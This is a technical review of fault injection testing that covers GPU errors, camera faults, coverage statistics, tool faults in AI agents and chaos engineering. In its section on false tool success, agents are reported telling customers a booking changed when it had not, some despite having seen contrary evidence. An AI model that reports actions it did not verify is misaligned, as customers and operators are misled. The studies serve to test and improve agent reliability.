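A tester who flips random bits assumes that real faults look like random flips. Tung and colleagues at Nvidia checked this with a detailed simulation of one of the company's data-centre GPUs, reduced to two of its processing blocks. They fixed one wire at a time at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small programs, mostly additions and multiplications in various number formats. The simulations took more than three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing some 600 million wrong values, and 28,000 cases in which the chip reported an error or the program hung.

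| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in place of the correct number | 50.68% |
| Other wrong but valid number | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Among the wrong results that were valid numbers, fewer than 40 per cent differed from the correct value by a single bit. Defective circuits flipped the lowest bits most often and the exponent bits, which caused the damage in the training experiment, least often.

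The errors also came in patterns. A fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a processing block's output, mostly by leaving zeros where results should have been. Wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth place, because a GPU processes numbers in fixed-size groups.

The simulation's fault model excludes wires that are only slow. Its share of zeros may also be too high for ordinary programs, because the output memory started at zero and a calculation that never ran left a zero behind. In a real training run, the skipped calculation would probably leave an old value, which is harder to recognise. Real defective GPUs are also less regular than a stuck wire. ByteDance's engineers found that some errors appeared only for certain inputs or once in millions of repetitions.

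These results limit what the many studies that inject only single flips can support. Yang and colleagues defend the practice for particle strikes on memory, where single flips contribute most of the vulnerability. Bires and colleagues use single flips to compare sampling methods and do not claim they are realistic. Both uses are reasonable, but it is a mistake to report coverage of single flips as coverage of defective chips.

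Fault injection tests can underrate or overrate a check. A checksum easily catches a typical entry that has become zero, so tests with low mantissa flips may make it look worse than it is. Range limits miss a zero because it is in range, so tests with high exponent flips make them look better than they are. A check for NaN and infinity would catch only 1 per cent of the wrong values, although one such value in a run is enough to raise the alarm.

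Tung and colleagues propose a compromise that runs as fast as tensor-level injection. Their tool first samples the kind of corruption (zero, NaN, infinity or other flips) using the frequencies from the circuit simulation. It then samples the number and position of the flipped bits in the same way, and spaces the errors at the regular distances seen in memory.

### Faults in sensors and data

A working chip can still receive bad data. The table lists five common camera faults in driverless cars, a way to inject each one, and a check that should catch it.

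| Fault | How to inject it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Repeat one image, giving each copy a new time stamp | Comparison of successive images |
| Delayed | Hold every image back by 300 milliseconds | Time stamp |
| Missing | Drop images, singly or in a row | Sequence number |
| Noisy | Add random errors to the pixels | Score for unfamiliar inputs |
| Swapped | Exchange the left and right cameras | Comparison with radar |

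The copies in the first row need new time stamps because faulty software can put a fresh stamp on an old image.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide 94 ready-made routines for injecting sensor faults: 41 for cameras, 27 for laser scanners and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity. The toolkit injects faults in bursts and labels every image or scan with the fault's type and severity. A team can compare a monitor's alarms with those labels to calculate the monitor's coverage, false alarm rate and detection delay from a single recording. The researchers illustrate the faults on real driving data but do not test a monitor.

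*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of how missing camera images affect driving. A simulator supplied the road and traffic, while the driving software ran on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry. The cameras delivered ten images a second. The table gives the percentage of successful manoeuvres as more images went missing.

| Manoeuvre | 1% missing | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
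| Following another vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

Missing images made nearly half of the overtaking attempts fail, but a team that tested only vehicle following would conclude that the software copes well with them. The results suggest a simple fallback of forbidding overtaking as soon as more than a few images in a thousand go missing, while letting the car continue in its lane.

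A fault model that specifies only the percentage of missing images is incomplete. Ten per cent could mean that the car loses every tenth image or that it receives no images for one whole second in every ten, so a team should test both patterns.

Yuan and Kurdahi also report the effects of bit flips in three parts of the software. Flips did the most harm in the control part, which sends commands to the steering and brakes, and the least in perception. All these figures measure whether the manoeuvre succeeded, so they show where the car needs a check but not whether any check works.

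Writing such tests by hand takes an estimated 12 hours for each kind of fault. FaultGene uses a language model to write them in about 10 minutes. The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the handmade tests but were sometimes milder. For example, with 10 per cent of images missing, 62 per cent of overtaking attempts succeeded in the generated tests, compared with 55 per cent in the handmade ones.

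### How many injections are enough

Suppose a check catches every one of *n* injected faults. If its true coverage were *c*, the probability of such a perfect result would be *c*<sup>n</sup>. For *c* = 0.99 and *n* = 299,

0.99<sup>299</sup> = 0.0495,

which is just under 5 per cent. A check with coverage below 99 per cent would be even less likely to get through. So 299 injections without a miss support a claim of at least 99 per cent coverage, with 95 per cent confidence. A claim of 99.9 per cent takes 2,995. If the team decides in advance to allow one miss, the 99 per cent claim takes 473.

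Only faults that have an effect count towards the 299. In the invented mammogram campaign, 70 per cent of the faults were masked, so the team would need about 1,000 injections to get 299 that count. The faults must also be independent draws. If the team injects 299 flips into one layer while the network reads one image, it learns little about other layers and images.

Most important, the claim covers only faults drawn from the stated fault model. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, one type of checksum caught all 20 single-bit faults, which supports a coverage of only about 86 per cent. When the experimenters confined the injected errors to one row to probe a blind spot, the checksum caught none of 10. That blind spot is the real problem, and more single-bit trials would have missed it.

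Estimating how often each outcome occurs is a different task. Yang and colleagues injected 3,000 faults for each measurement. At 99 per cent confidence, the margin of error is at most

2.576 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000) = 0.0235,

or 2.35 percentage points.

### Weighting faults by how often they occur

Real faults don't arrive in equal numbers of each kind, so injecting equal numbers, though convenient, can misstate a check's coverage. Suppose a check catches 95 per cent of bit flips in stored weights and 40 per cent of control faults. With 500 injections of each, the plain average is 67.5 per cent. If nine out of ten faults in service are flips in weights and the rest are control faults, the true coverage is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 per cent. If six out of ten are control faults, it is 62 per cent.

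In general, if kind *k* makes up a share *W*<sub>k</sub> of real faults and the check catches a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of them, the coverage is

Σ<sub>k</sub> *W*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>.

Statisticians call the separate kinds of fault strata. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) derives confidence limits for such estimates. The least reliable term is usually *W*<sub>k</sub>, the share of each kind, because fault records from service omit errors that nobody noticed. A team that doesn't know the shares should publish the result for each kind and give the lowest as a lower bound on the overall result.

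Strata can also reduce the number of injections needed. Bires and colleagues' TreeFI method sorts a layer's numbers into ranges in which a given bit flip has a similar effect. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or hard to predict, then weights each range's failure rate by how often its numbers occur. To estimate the failure rate for activations in the small classifier within 1 percentage point at 99 per cent confidence, TreeFI took 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. An earlier statistical method with the same target took 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. The classifier was small enough to test all 9.4 million possible faults, and TreeFI's estimates were within the target margin of those results.

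Fault-injection results also need to be weighted by how long data stays in memory. A model weight may be stored for months, while an activation lasts a fraction of a second, so a random flip is much more likely to hit the weight. In one program that Schirmeier and colleagues tested, coverage was 59 per cent when they counted every memory read equally, and 88 per cent when they weighted each result by how long the data had waited in memory to be read.

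### When masked faults make a check look good

*ISimDL* (2023) reports that random sampling can reach every possible fault but wastes most of its injections on harmless ones, while a more targeted method found damaging faults about 80 per cent of the time but explored only about a fifth of the possibilities. Tung and colleagues saved time by first excluding wires that a program could never exercise, which in one case cut the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507. Such shortcuts are sound as long as the final figure accounts for the faults they leave out.

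Counting masked faults as successes can make a program look safer than it is. Schirmeier and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny program that prints "Hi". It uses 16 bits of memory for eight processor cycles, so there are 16 × 8 = 128 possible bit flips. Of these, 48 spoil the output, so the program survives 62.5 per cent of faults. They then add four instructions at the start that do nothing. There are now 16 × 12 = 192 possible flips, of which the same 48 spoil the output, and the survival rate rises to 75 per cent. The program is no safer, because the added instructions only make it run longer, which adds harmless flips to the total.

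The same thing happened with a real protection method, which added checksums and duplicate data to a test program. The share of faults that the program survived rose from 87.1 to 98.8 per cent. But the protected version ran 32 times as long and used more memory, so many more random bit flips could occur during a run. The number of possible flips that caused a failure rose from 86 million to 502 million. At a constant rate of random flips, the protected program would therefore fail nearly six times as often.

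A team should therefore compare a network with and without a check by the expected number of failures per task, which is the share of faults that cause a failure multiplied by the number of faults expected during the task. If a check halves that share but doubles the running time and leaves memory use unchanged, it does not reduce the expected failures from random flips in memory, because twice as many flips are expected during the task.

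## Injecting tool, network and message faults into AI agents

An AI agent can fail even when every chip computes correctly, because it depends on replies from other programs. Suppose an airline uses an agent to change customers' bookings. The agent's software exchanges data with a language model and a booking tool, and it may also exchange messages with other agents that share the work. Testers can inject faults into any of these exchanges without changing the agent.

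### Where the faults go in

*AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injects faults at the model interface. The software intercepts replies from the language model's server and can cut a reply short, empty it, garble it or replace it with an error message. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) inject faults at the tool call. Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. It can pass a call through unchanged, delay it, drop it or alter the result. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter messages after one agent sends them and before another reads them.

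The table gives the main kinds of fault, with examples for the airline's agent.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message | The flight search reports that it is unavailable |
| Delay | A correct reply, late | The seat map takes 30 seconds to arrive |
| Dropped reply | Nothing | The booking tool never answers, and may or may not have changed the booking |
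| Truncated reply | Part of a correct reply | A list of 40 flights stops after 12 |
| Wrong value | A valid reply with false content | The return date is a week too early |
| False success | Confirmation of something that did not happen | The tool reports a new flight, but the booking is unchanged |

A truncated list, a wrong date or a false confirmation can look like a normal reply because it arrives on time and in a valid format.

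The test procedure is much the same as for chips, but the clean run is a less exact reference because a language model's output is partly random, so two clean runs of the same task can differ. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran each task with three random seeds and compared runs with the faults switched on and off. They also ran the tasks without MCP-Injector and found no clear sign that the program itself affected the scores.

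### A fault profile from public bug reports

A test result depends on the mix of faults injected, and Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on the public records of 1,774 open-source projects that provide MCP tools. They used a language model to sort 57,240 threads, each containing a bug report or proposed code change and its discussion. Most threads did not describe a failure. The model could identify both the kind of fault and how long it lasted in 13,824 threads. Explicit errors made up 71 per cent of these faults, wrong or malformed results 19 per cent, and delays and dropped replies 10 per cent. Ninety-one per cent of the faults were permanent.

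The experiment used 25 tasks, three software frameworks for building agents, and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Each combination ran with three seeds under three conditions (no injector, an idle injector, and injected faults), for a total of 1,350 runs. A separate language model scored the results.

Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Counting only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of this drop, because the agents still finished 93 per cent of the runs with faults. Among tasks they finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57 per cent.

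The larger model was no more resilient than the smaller one. Both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, and the larger one finished slightly fewer runs, 91 per cent against 96. But the estimated difference in the share kept is rough, with a confidence interval running from 39 percentage points in the smaller model's favour to 37 in the larger one's. The comparison also covers only two models from one family, run with the same limit on how much text they could process at once.

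The drop in scores from 8.08 to 3.23 mainly reflects how much the tasks depend on tools, because of how MCP-Injector applied its faults. It chose a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to any tool. After a permanent error, even a perfect agent had no working tools and could not have looked up live data. The average score fell by 97 per cent on a task that needed current information about games, but by only 19 per cent on a unit-conversion task, which a model can do from memory.

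Permanent faults probably make up a smaller share of faults in service than in the profile, because people are more likely to report bugs they can reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mix a stress profile. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether agents recover when a retry would work. It also left out truncated replies and changes in the format of tool results.

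The agents' written reasoning is more informative than their average score. The agents typically treated a permanent fault as temporary and kept calling the broken tool with slightly different inputs. In one run, an agent wrote that it might not have permission and could stop, but it continued until it ran out of turns.

The scoring would also lead a team that relied on it to favour unsupported answers over honest reports of failure. One agent told the user that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try another way, and it scored 0 on every measure. Another did its unit conversions from memory without calling the tool, and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

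### Which designs held up

Retries make a large difference when faults are temporary. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected faults, most of which a retry could clear, into 15 to 20 per cent of tool calls. Agents still completed 96 per cent of their tasks when the faults were a mixture of timeouts, rate limits, partial results and changed data formats. The tasks were short, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight, and the models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) are now old.

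*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents by injecting 15 kinds of fault. It rewrote the agents' instructions, altered their output and sent messages to the wrong recipients. The table compares four of the studies.

| Study | Faults | Design that did best | What was hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits, partial or changed tool results | A simple loop of reasoning and tool calls | Altered results, which the recovery figures leave out |
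| Jia and colleagues | Bad plans, false statements, conflicting instructions, repeated messages | A loop in which one agent checks another's answer | False statements in well-formed text |
| Tan and colleagues | Failed, late, empty, truncated or garbled model replies | Systems that revise their work repeatedly | Truncated replies |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, late, partial, altered or outdated messages | A second path for the same evidence | Partial messages |

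Pipelines, in which each agent hands its work to the next, did badly in several of these tests. Tan and colleagues ran four systems on the same programming benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Faults reduced the success rate of MapCoder, a pipeline of planning, coding and debugging agents, by 49 percentage points. Two systems that revise their code repeatedly lost only 18 and 19 points. A single fault early in a pipeline could cut success by up to 84 per cent.

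Jia and colleagues found a similar gap. MetaGPT, a system that passes work from one agent to the next in a line, solved as few as 44 per cent of its usual tasks when the plan was faulty. Table-Critic, in which a judging agent can send an answer back for correction, still solved more than 89 per cent of its usual tasks. MetaGPT was writing programs and Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the gap. Tan and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because their systems did the same work.

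Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements of agents on 100 tasks. In the sequential arrangement, a worker's evidence went through a verifier to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical arrangement, the evidence went back to a supervisor. The flat arrangement used the sequential path but also sent the evidence straight to the decision-maker. When faults were injected, the flat arrangement completed 53 per cent of its runs and the other two about 3 per cent each.

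Most of that advantage came from the experiment's design, because the direct path carried a copy of the evidence from before the injector altered it. When a fault occurred before the paths split, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. In a follow-up test that corrupted every path, all 18 flat runs failed. Because a second path protects only against faults that don't affect it, a tester should also inject faults that affect both.

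When Jia and colleagues repeated, looped or misdirected messages in MetaGPT, the system kept more than 93 per cent of its successes. Its software discards duplicates and irrelevant messages before an agent reads them. Zhou and colleagues removed or changed the information itself, and 80 per cent of the affected runs failed. Some of those runs reached the correct final answer but still failed because the scoring often required valid evidence as well. A system described as robust to message faults may therefore tolerate repeated or misdirected messages but not missing or altered information.

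### Faults that passed unnoticed

Of the 8,335 failed runs for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 1,722 (21 per cent) showed no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76 per cent for partial messages, 26 per cent for altered content, and zero for messages that missed a deadline or disappeared on the way to the verifier. In one run, a message lost three required fields on its way to the verifier, but the verifier accepted it because what remained was still a valid message.

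The second path removed many visible failures but hardly any silent ones. Silent failures made up about 18 per cent of all failures in the sequential and hierarchical arrangements and 52 per cent in the flat one. A team's success rate could therefore rise sharply while its remaining failures became harder to find.

Tan and colleagues found that truncated replies were the most harmful fault and one of the hardest to diagnose. Methods that diagnose faults from a run's record correctly identified truncation only 4.3 per cent of the time. In Gupta's tests, by contrast, agents completed 78 of 80 runs with partial tool results and 75 of 80 with rate limits, the most harmful fault in those tests. The difference of three runs is too small to rank the two faults. Gupta's short tasks may have needed little of the missing data, whereas a truncated program usually won't run.

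### Stronger models and second looks

The studies disagree on whether a stronger model makes an agent more resilient. Zhou and colleagues compared failed runs with runs of the same task and fault on a different model. Changing the model turned at most 4.5 per cent of the failures into successes, while changing to the flat arrangement did so for 19 to 27 per cent. Tan and colleagues tested four models and found the same ranking of designs with each. The two models Gupta tested were about equally reliable, although one cost 82 times as much to run.

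Jia and colleagues found larger effects, with GPT-5 holding up better than the weaker DeepSeek-V3 in one test and worse in another. When they put false statements into MetaGPT's work, the system kept 45 per cent of its successes with GPT-5 and 23 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 was better at comparing the statements with the original task. But when they told Table-Critic's judging agent to trust another agent without checking, and then put errors into the other agent's reasoning, the system kept only 6 per cent of its successes with GPT-5 and 71 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the errors.

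These results are compatible. A stronger model can make better use of evidence that contradicts a false statement, if its instructions allow it to object, but it can't recover a booking record that never arrived. A higher benchmark score does not predict how well a new model will handle the faults its agent is likely to face, so a team should test the model with those faults.

The evidence on self-reflection is also mixed. Gupta compared ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which adds a step in which the agent reflects on what went wrong before trying again. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 per cent). Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67 per cent) and made more extra tool calls per fault. With so few faults, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that reflection does harm, but there is no sign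 that it helped.

Table-Critic's feedback loop, however, worked well against bad plans. Its judging agent could compare an answer with the table, whereas an agent reflecting on a timeout learns little except that the call failed. A second check is most useful when it brings in new information, as is also the case when a language model reviews its own answers.

Zhou and colleagues studied 110 runs of a website-administration task in which a message with the result of a step went missing. In 82 runs, the agents later obtained another copy of the table they needed, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When a message contained corrupted evidence, sending it again repeated the error, but rereading the original source could correct it.

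An agent can check its evidence and read the source again only if the check fails. In a test of this approach, rejecting incomplete evidence and fetching a new copy raised the success rate with partial messages from 56 to 100 per cent. Fetching a new copy only after a failed check also used two fewer network requests per clean run than fetching one every time. The method failed when the same fault also corrupted the new copy.

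### An airline tool that reports a false success

A false report of success is harder to deal with than a missing message, because the agent has no obvious reason to check again. For example, a customer might ask an airline's AI agent to move a booking to a later flight, and the booking tool might report that the change was made when it wasn't.

1. The agent calls the booking tool with the new flight.
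2. The injector blocks the change but returns the tool's normal message, "status: success".
3. The database still contains the old flight.
4. The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed.

Step 4 is a failure because the customer may go to the airport at the wrong time. But step 4 alone doesn't show whether the agent ignored evidence. The agent had evidence against the success message if it had already read the booking and seen the old flight; otherwise, the message was its only evidence.

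He, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *SSCBench* by running five models on simulated airline and retail tasks, with 1,191 faulted runs. The false success was one of four faults, along with an earlier return date, a wrong payment method and a wrong product option. A model faced a faulted task only if it had first completed the clean version. The researchers also confirmed that in every case an agent could use its normal tools to discover the truth before relying on the false information.

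The main analysis includes 141 runs with a false report of success, and the agent relied on that report in 101 of them. The table divides the runs by when the agent first saw the unchanged booking.

| Unchanged booking seen | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first acting on the report or mentioning the change | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

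In 44 of the 101 runs, the agent saw the contradiction at some point. It ignored evidence it already had in only 17 of those runs, and in the other 27 it made the claim first and checked later. Agents accepted the false success in 72 per cent of runs overall, but in 30 per cent (17 of 57) when the contrary evidence was visible first. The 72 per cent figure therefore should not be read as the rate at which agents disregard contrary evidence.

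An agent that doesn't check the booking needs software that reads it after every change. If the agent checks but still reports success, the software must also compare the booking with the request and block the claim if they differ. The models differed greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not read the booking back in any of its 30 runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna read it before making a claim in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. At least 13 of the 17 runs that ignored visible evidence came from DeepSeek's smaller Flash model.

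Small changes to the interface had a large effect. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged four of the models to read the booking back, the number of runs with a read-back fell from 61 to 18 out of 115. In those 18 runs, the agent read the booking back only after it had used the report. The agents relied on the false success in all 115 runs, up from 76. A prompt that happens to encourage checking is therefore weak protection, because the next edit may remove the cue.

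In 26 of the 27 cases where the agent saw the truth later, it had stopped claiming success by the end of the run. This doesn't show that it had moved the booking or corrected the customer's plans. In 14 of the 17 cases where the agent had seen the contradiction first, it still claimed success at the end.

Grading such runs automatically is difficult. He and colleagues gave a language model a description of the fault and asked it to judge each run. Of the 20 judged runs in which the agent met a fault but did not rely on it, the judge wrongly marked 16 as failures. The best automatic method found the exact step where the agent first relied on the false information in only about half of cases. A team that uses such a judge should compare its verdicts with human ones, both on whether the agent failed and on when the evidence appeared.

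### Actions with an unknown outcome

If the booking tool's reply is lost, the agent can't tell whether the booking was made. Retrying could create a second booking, while assuming success could hide that none was made. The same problem arises when a refund request times out.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how well several versions of an agent's software handle this situation. Xu recorded 96 model responses for 24 invented cases and replayed them, so every version attempted the same actions. The tests stopped the program at chosen moments, such as just after the tool had acted but before the agent's software recorded the result. A separate log on the tool's side recorded what happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

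The full version wrote down each action before sending it and attached an idempotency key. After a crash, it looked up the action on the tool's side. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an action. Each of three simpler versions repeated an action in 117 trials.

Xu then switched off only the lookup. There were still no repeated actions, but in all 100 trials where the program crashed after the tool had acted, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. With the lookup on, it could do so every time. The idempotency key prevented the customer's flight from being changed twice, but did not establish whether it had been changed at all.

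This result partly reflects a design choice, because Xu's software does not resend an unfinished action automatically. If a service returns its stored result when it receives the same key again, as in the refund example, a retry can settle whether the action went through. An agent needs the lookup when the service doesn't work that way, or when the agent's own software has lost the key.

A second set of trials dropped or delayed the tool's reply. The simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. All the repeats came from two operations, adding an alert and updating a ticket. Changes to the state of a case were never repeated, because the tool accepted a change only if the case was still in the expected earlier state. An airline's booking tool could use the same protection by accepting "move from flight A to flight B" only while the booking is still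 on flight A.

The full version was much slower than the simplest one. It completed 3 actions a second on the Windows machine and 42 on the Linux machine, while the simplest version completed 21 and 319. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record of the result. When Xu prevented these records from being saved, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. For a booking change, that delay may be better than a false confirmation, but a service that sends thousands of harmless notifications might reasonably choose otherwise.

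The evidence comes from one developer's software and a simulated tool that handled keys correctly. The 200 trials reused a small set of cases, so they are not 200 independent successes. They still show that "no duplicates" and "known outcome" need separate tests.

### A test list for agents

These tests use the airline's agent but apply to any agent that changes records. Each test needs repeated runs. When He and colleagues repeated the same case with the same model, the stage at which the agent saw the contradiction varied in 11 of 89 groups of runs.

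1. Read back after writing. Block a booking change but return "success". The software should read the booking before the agent says anything to the customer, and the agent should report that the flight has not changed. Repeat the test after every edit to the prompt.
2. Distinguish "failed" from "unknown". Drop one reply before the tool acts and another after it has acted. The agent receives the same thing in both cases, so its software should record "unknown" each time and look up the booking. Both runs should end with exactly one change.
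3. Reject incomplete evidence. Remove the fare conditions from a message between two agents but keep its format valid. The receiving agent's software should notice the missing field and fetch the conditions from the original source.
4. Break the backup too. Corrupt the first reply, the retry and any second path. The agent should stop and ask for help instead of choosing one of the bad answers.
5. Report what was not done. Ask for a new flight, a seat and a meal, and make the seat tool fail permanently. The agent should stop retrying after a set limit, complete the rest and tell the customer that it did not reserve a seat. The scoring should give credit for that statement and none for a seat number the agent made up.

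## Testing live systems and judging whether the evidence is enough

An agent that passes these tests on simulated customers may still fail with real ones, because a test copy never matches the live system exactly. Chaos testing partly addresses this problem by injecting faults into the live system in a controlled experiment, usually on a small share of its users.

### How Netflix developed chaos testing

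The method comes from Netflix, whose video service runs on thousands of servers. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, Chaos Monkey, that shut down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers could respond quickly. Engineers came to design every service to survive losing a server. Netflix then added monthly exercises that simulate losing a whole Amazon data-centre region.

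Some failures appear only when services interact. In one case at Netflix, a service returned a temporary error, a cache stored it, and other programs that made the same request got the error too. Testing the service or the cache alone would probably have missed this, and Netflix could not build a full copy of its system to test them together.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of the method last updated in 2019, describes the core of the experiment. With a stopping rule and a repair step, it runs as follows:

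1. Choose a measure of normal service. Netflix uses the number of videos that users start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern.
2. Predict that the measure will stay normal both for users exposed to the fault and for a control group.
3. Inject the fault for the exposed group only.
4. Compare the groups, and stop early if the harm reaches a preset limit.
5. Repair any weakness and repeat the test, then keep running it as the system changes.

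*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix can test whether people are still able to start videos, as they should be, when the service that remembers where they stopped watching fails. Netflix's test platform makes calls to that service fail for a random 1 per cent of users and compares them with another 1 per cent. It counts successful and failed video starts every second, because the usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, too old to help stop a harmful experiment quickly. Experiments run only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and together they may affect at most 5 per cent of the traffic in any region.

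These experiments exposed several badly set timeouts. In one, engineers delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. The timeout was so long that waiting calls used up all the capacity, and for a while the software gave every request the fallback response. Shortening the timeout solved the problem.

The platform also missed some failures because it could inject only one type of error at each point. One service passed its test but later caused an incident by failing in a different way. A fault that stops videos from playing on one brand of television barely changes the total number of video starts. Error counts are more sensitive to problems in small groups, but one device that fails repeatedly can distort them. To avoid false alarms, Netflix had to substantially raise the error limit at which tests stopped.

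### Measuring correctness as well as uptime

Counting video starts works for Netflix because a video that plays is usually the one the viewer chose. But an agent can reply promptly and fluently with false information without affecting any measure of uptime. In the tool-fault tests described earlier, agents finished 93 per cent of their runs, but their average score more than halved. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, a guide for companies that run agents, warns of systems that appear healthy in monitoring but deliver wrong or incomplete results.

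*Normal service* therefore has to include correctness, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) already argued for ordinary software. Useful measures for an agent are the share of its statements that match the records and the share of its claimed actions that happened. Complaints and repeat calls matter too, but they may arrive days later, so they can't trigger a stop.

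### A live test with stale order data

Suppose a shop's agent answers 20,000 questions about orders each day during office hours. It reads a copy of the order database that is normally less than a minute old. If the copy stops updating, the agent may tell customers that a parcel is still in the warehouse when it has already left.

In the designers' planned fallback, software checks the time stamp on each record and reads the original database instead if the record is more than 15 minutes old. If that fails, the agent tells the customer that it can't confirm the status and passes the question to staff. To test this, the team replaces the order record in some conversations with the version from 24 hours earlier, keeping its old time stamp.

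| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of answers that match the original database, plus response time and completed conversations |
| Prediction | The exposed group gets correct answers as often as the control group |
| Share exposed | 1 per cent of conversations, with another 1 per cent as the control group |
| Stopping limit | The second answer that presents an old status as current, or any attempt to refund or cancel an order using old data |
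| Pass mark | At most one such answer in 473 conversations about orders whose status has changed, and no such refund or cancellation attempt |

Only orders whose status has changed count towards the pass mark, because the old record still gives the right answer for the others. By the earlier calculation, one miss in 473 counted conversations supports a claim of at least 99 per cent coverage. If 30 per cent of orders change in a day, 60 of each day's 200 exposed conversations count, so the test takes eight working days. A second miss means the system has failed, so there is no reason to expose more customers.

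The test software has the true status, so it can hold each reply briefly, record any error and correct it before the customer sees it. This is easier if the agent also enters the status in a fixed field that software can compare with the database. Someone should then read a sample of replies to check that the text agrees with the field. The test software should also block refunds and cancellations for the exposed group.

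Whether 99 per cent is good enough depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. If copying stopped for a whole day, 6,000 customers would ask about orders that had changed, and 60 of them (1 per cent) could get a wrong answer. That many errors may be tolerable for parcels, but not for doses of medicine.

Two related tests should not start on live customers. One puts a fresh time stamp on the old record, which defeats the check. The team already expects this to cause wrong answers, so it should use test accounts until it has added another check, such as a comparison with the courier's tracking data. The other tests whether the original database can handle the load of an outage. Exposing 1 per cent of conversations sends it at most 200 extra questions a day, while a real outage would send all 20,000. If it couldn't cope, staff would face the same kind of queue as Waymo's remote staff did during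 the San Francisco power cut.

### When to keep the test away from users

O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Minimize Blast Radius*, from a book on chaos engineering, points out that the 1986 Chernobyl accident began with a test of backup power for coolant pumps. A live test is justified only if the system has already passed the same test offline, any harm would be small and reversible, and the team can stop the test before the harm spreads. The live test should also be able to reveal something that an offline test can't. The order test meets these conditions, but a test on a public road that keeps a car's emergency braking from detecting obstacles does not, because stopping the test can't undo a collision.

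Shadow traffic is a safer way to use real inputs. The team sends a copy of each live request to a second system and injects faults there, and nobody acts on the results. A hospital could corrupt copies of its mammograms while doctors see only the readings of the originals. A car maker could feed faulty camera images to a second braking program and record when it would have braked.

Shadow traffic can't show the effects of a system's decisions, because the car doesn't slow down when the shadow program brakes and a customer never replies to the shadow agent's answer. A simulator can show these effects, but only as accurately as its designers have modelled the road or the customer. A car maker therefore needs both methods, and then a closed track to test the real brakes.

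Even Netflix simulates some events. It can't switch off an Amazon region, so it redirects users as if the region had failed. Testing on live traffic may also be less common than chaos engineering's reputation suggests, since the review *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) found surprisingly few sources that dealt with it.

### What the standards require

Engineers who build safety-related electronics usually work to IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, or to ISO 26262 for cars. Both rate hardware checks by diagnostic coverage, which is fault coverage weighted by how often each dangerous failure occurs:

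diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures.

Both use three classes of coverage: low (60 per cent), medium (90 per cent) and high (99 per cent). According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), coverage often determines whether a chip design complies with ISO 26262, which also requires extensive fault injection.

ISO 26262 grades safety functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limit for dangerous random hardware failures as 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 at ASIL B and C. If a braking computer has 500 dangerous failures per billion hours, a check that detects 90 per cent of them leaves 50 undetected, five times the ASIL D limit. A check that detects 99 per cent leaves 5, which is within the limit.

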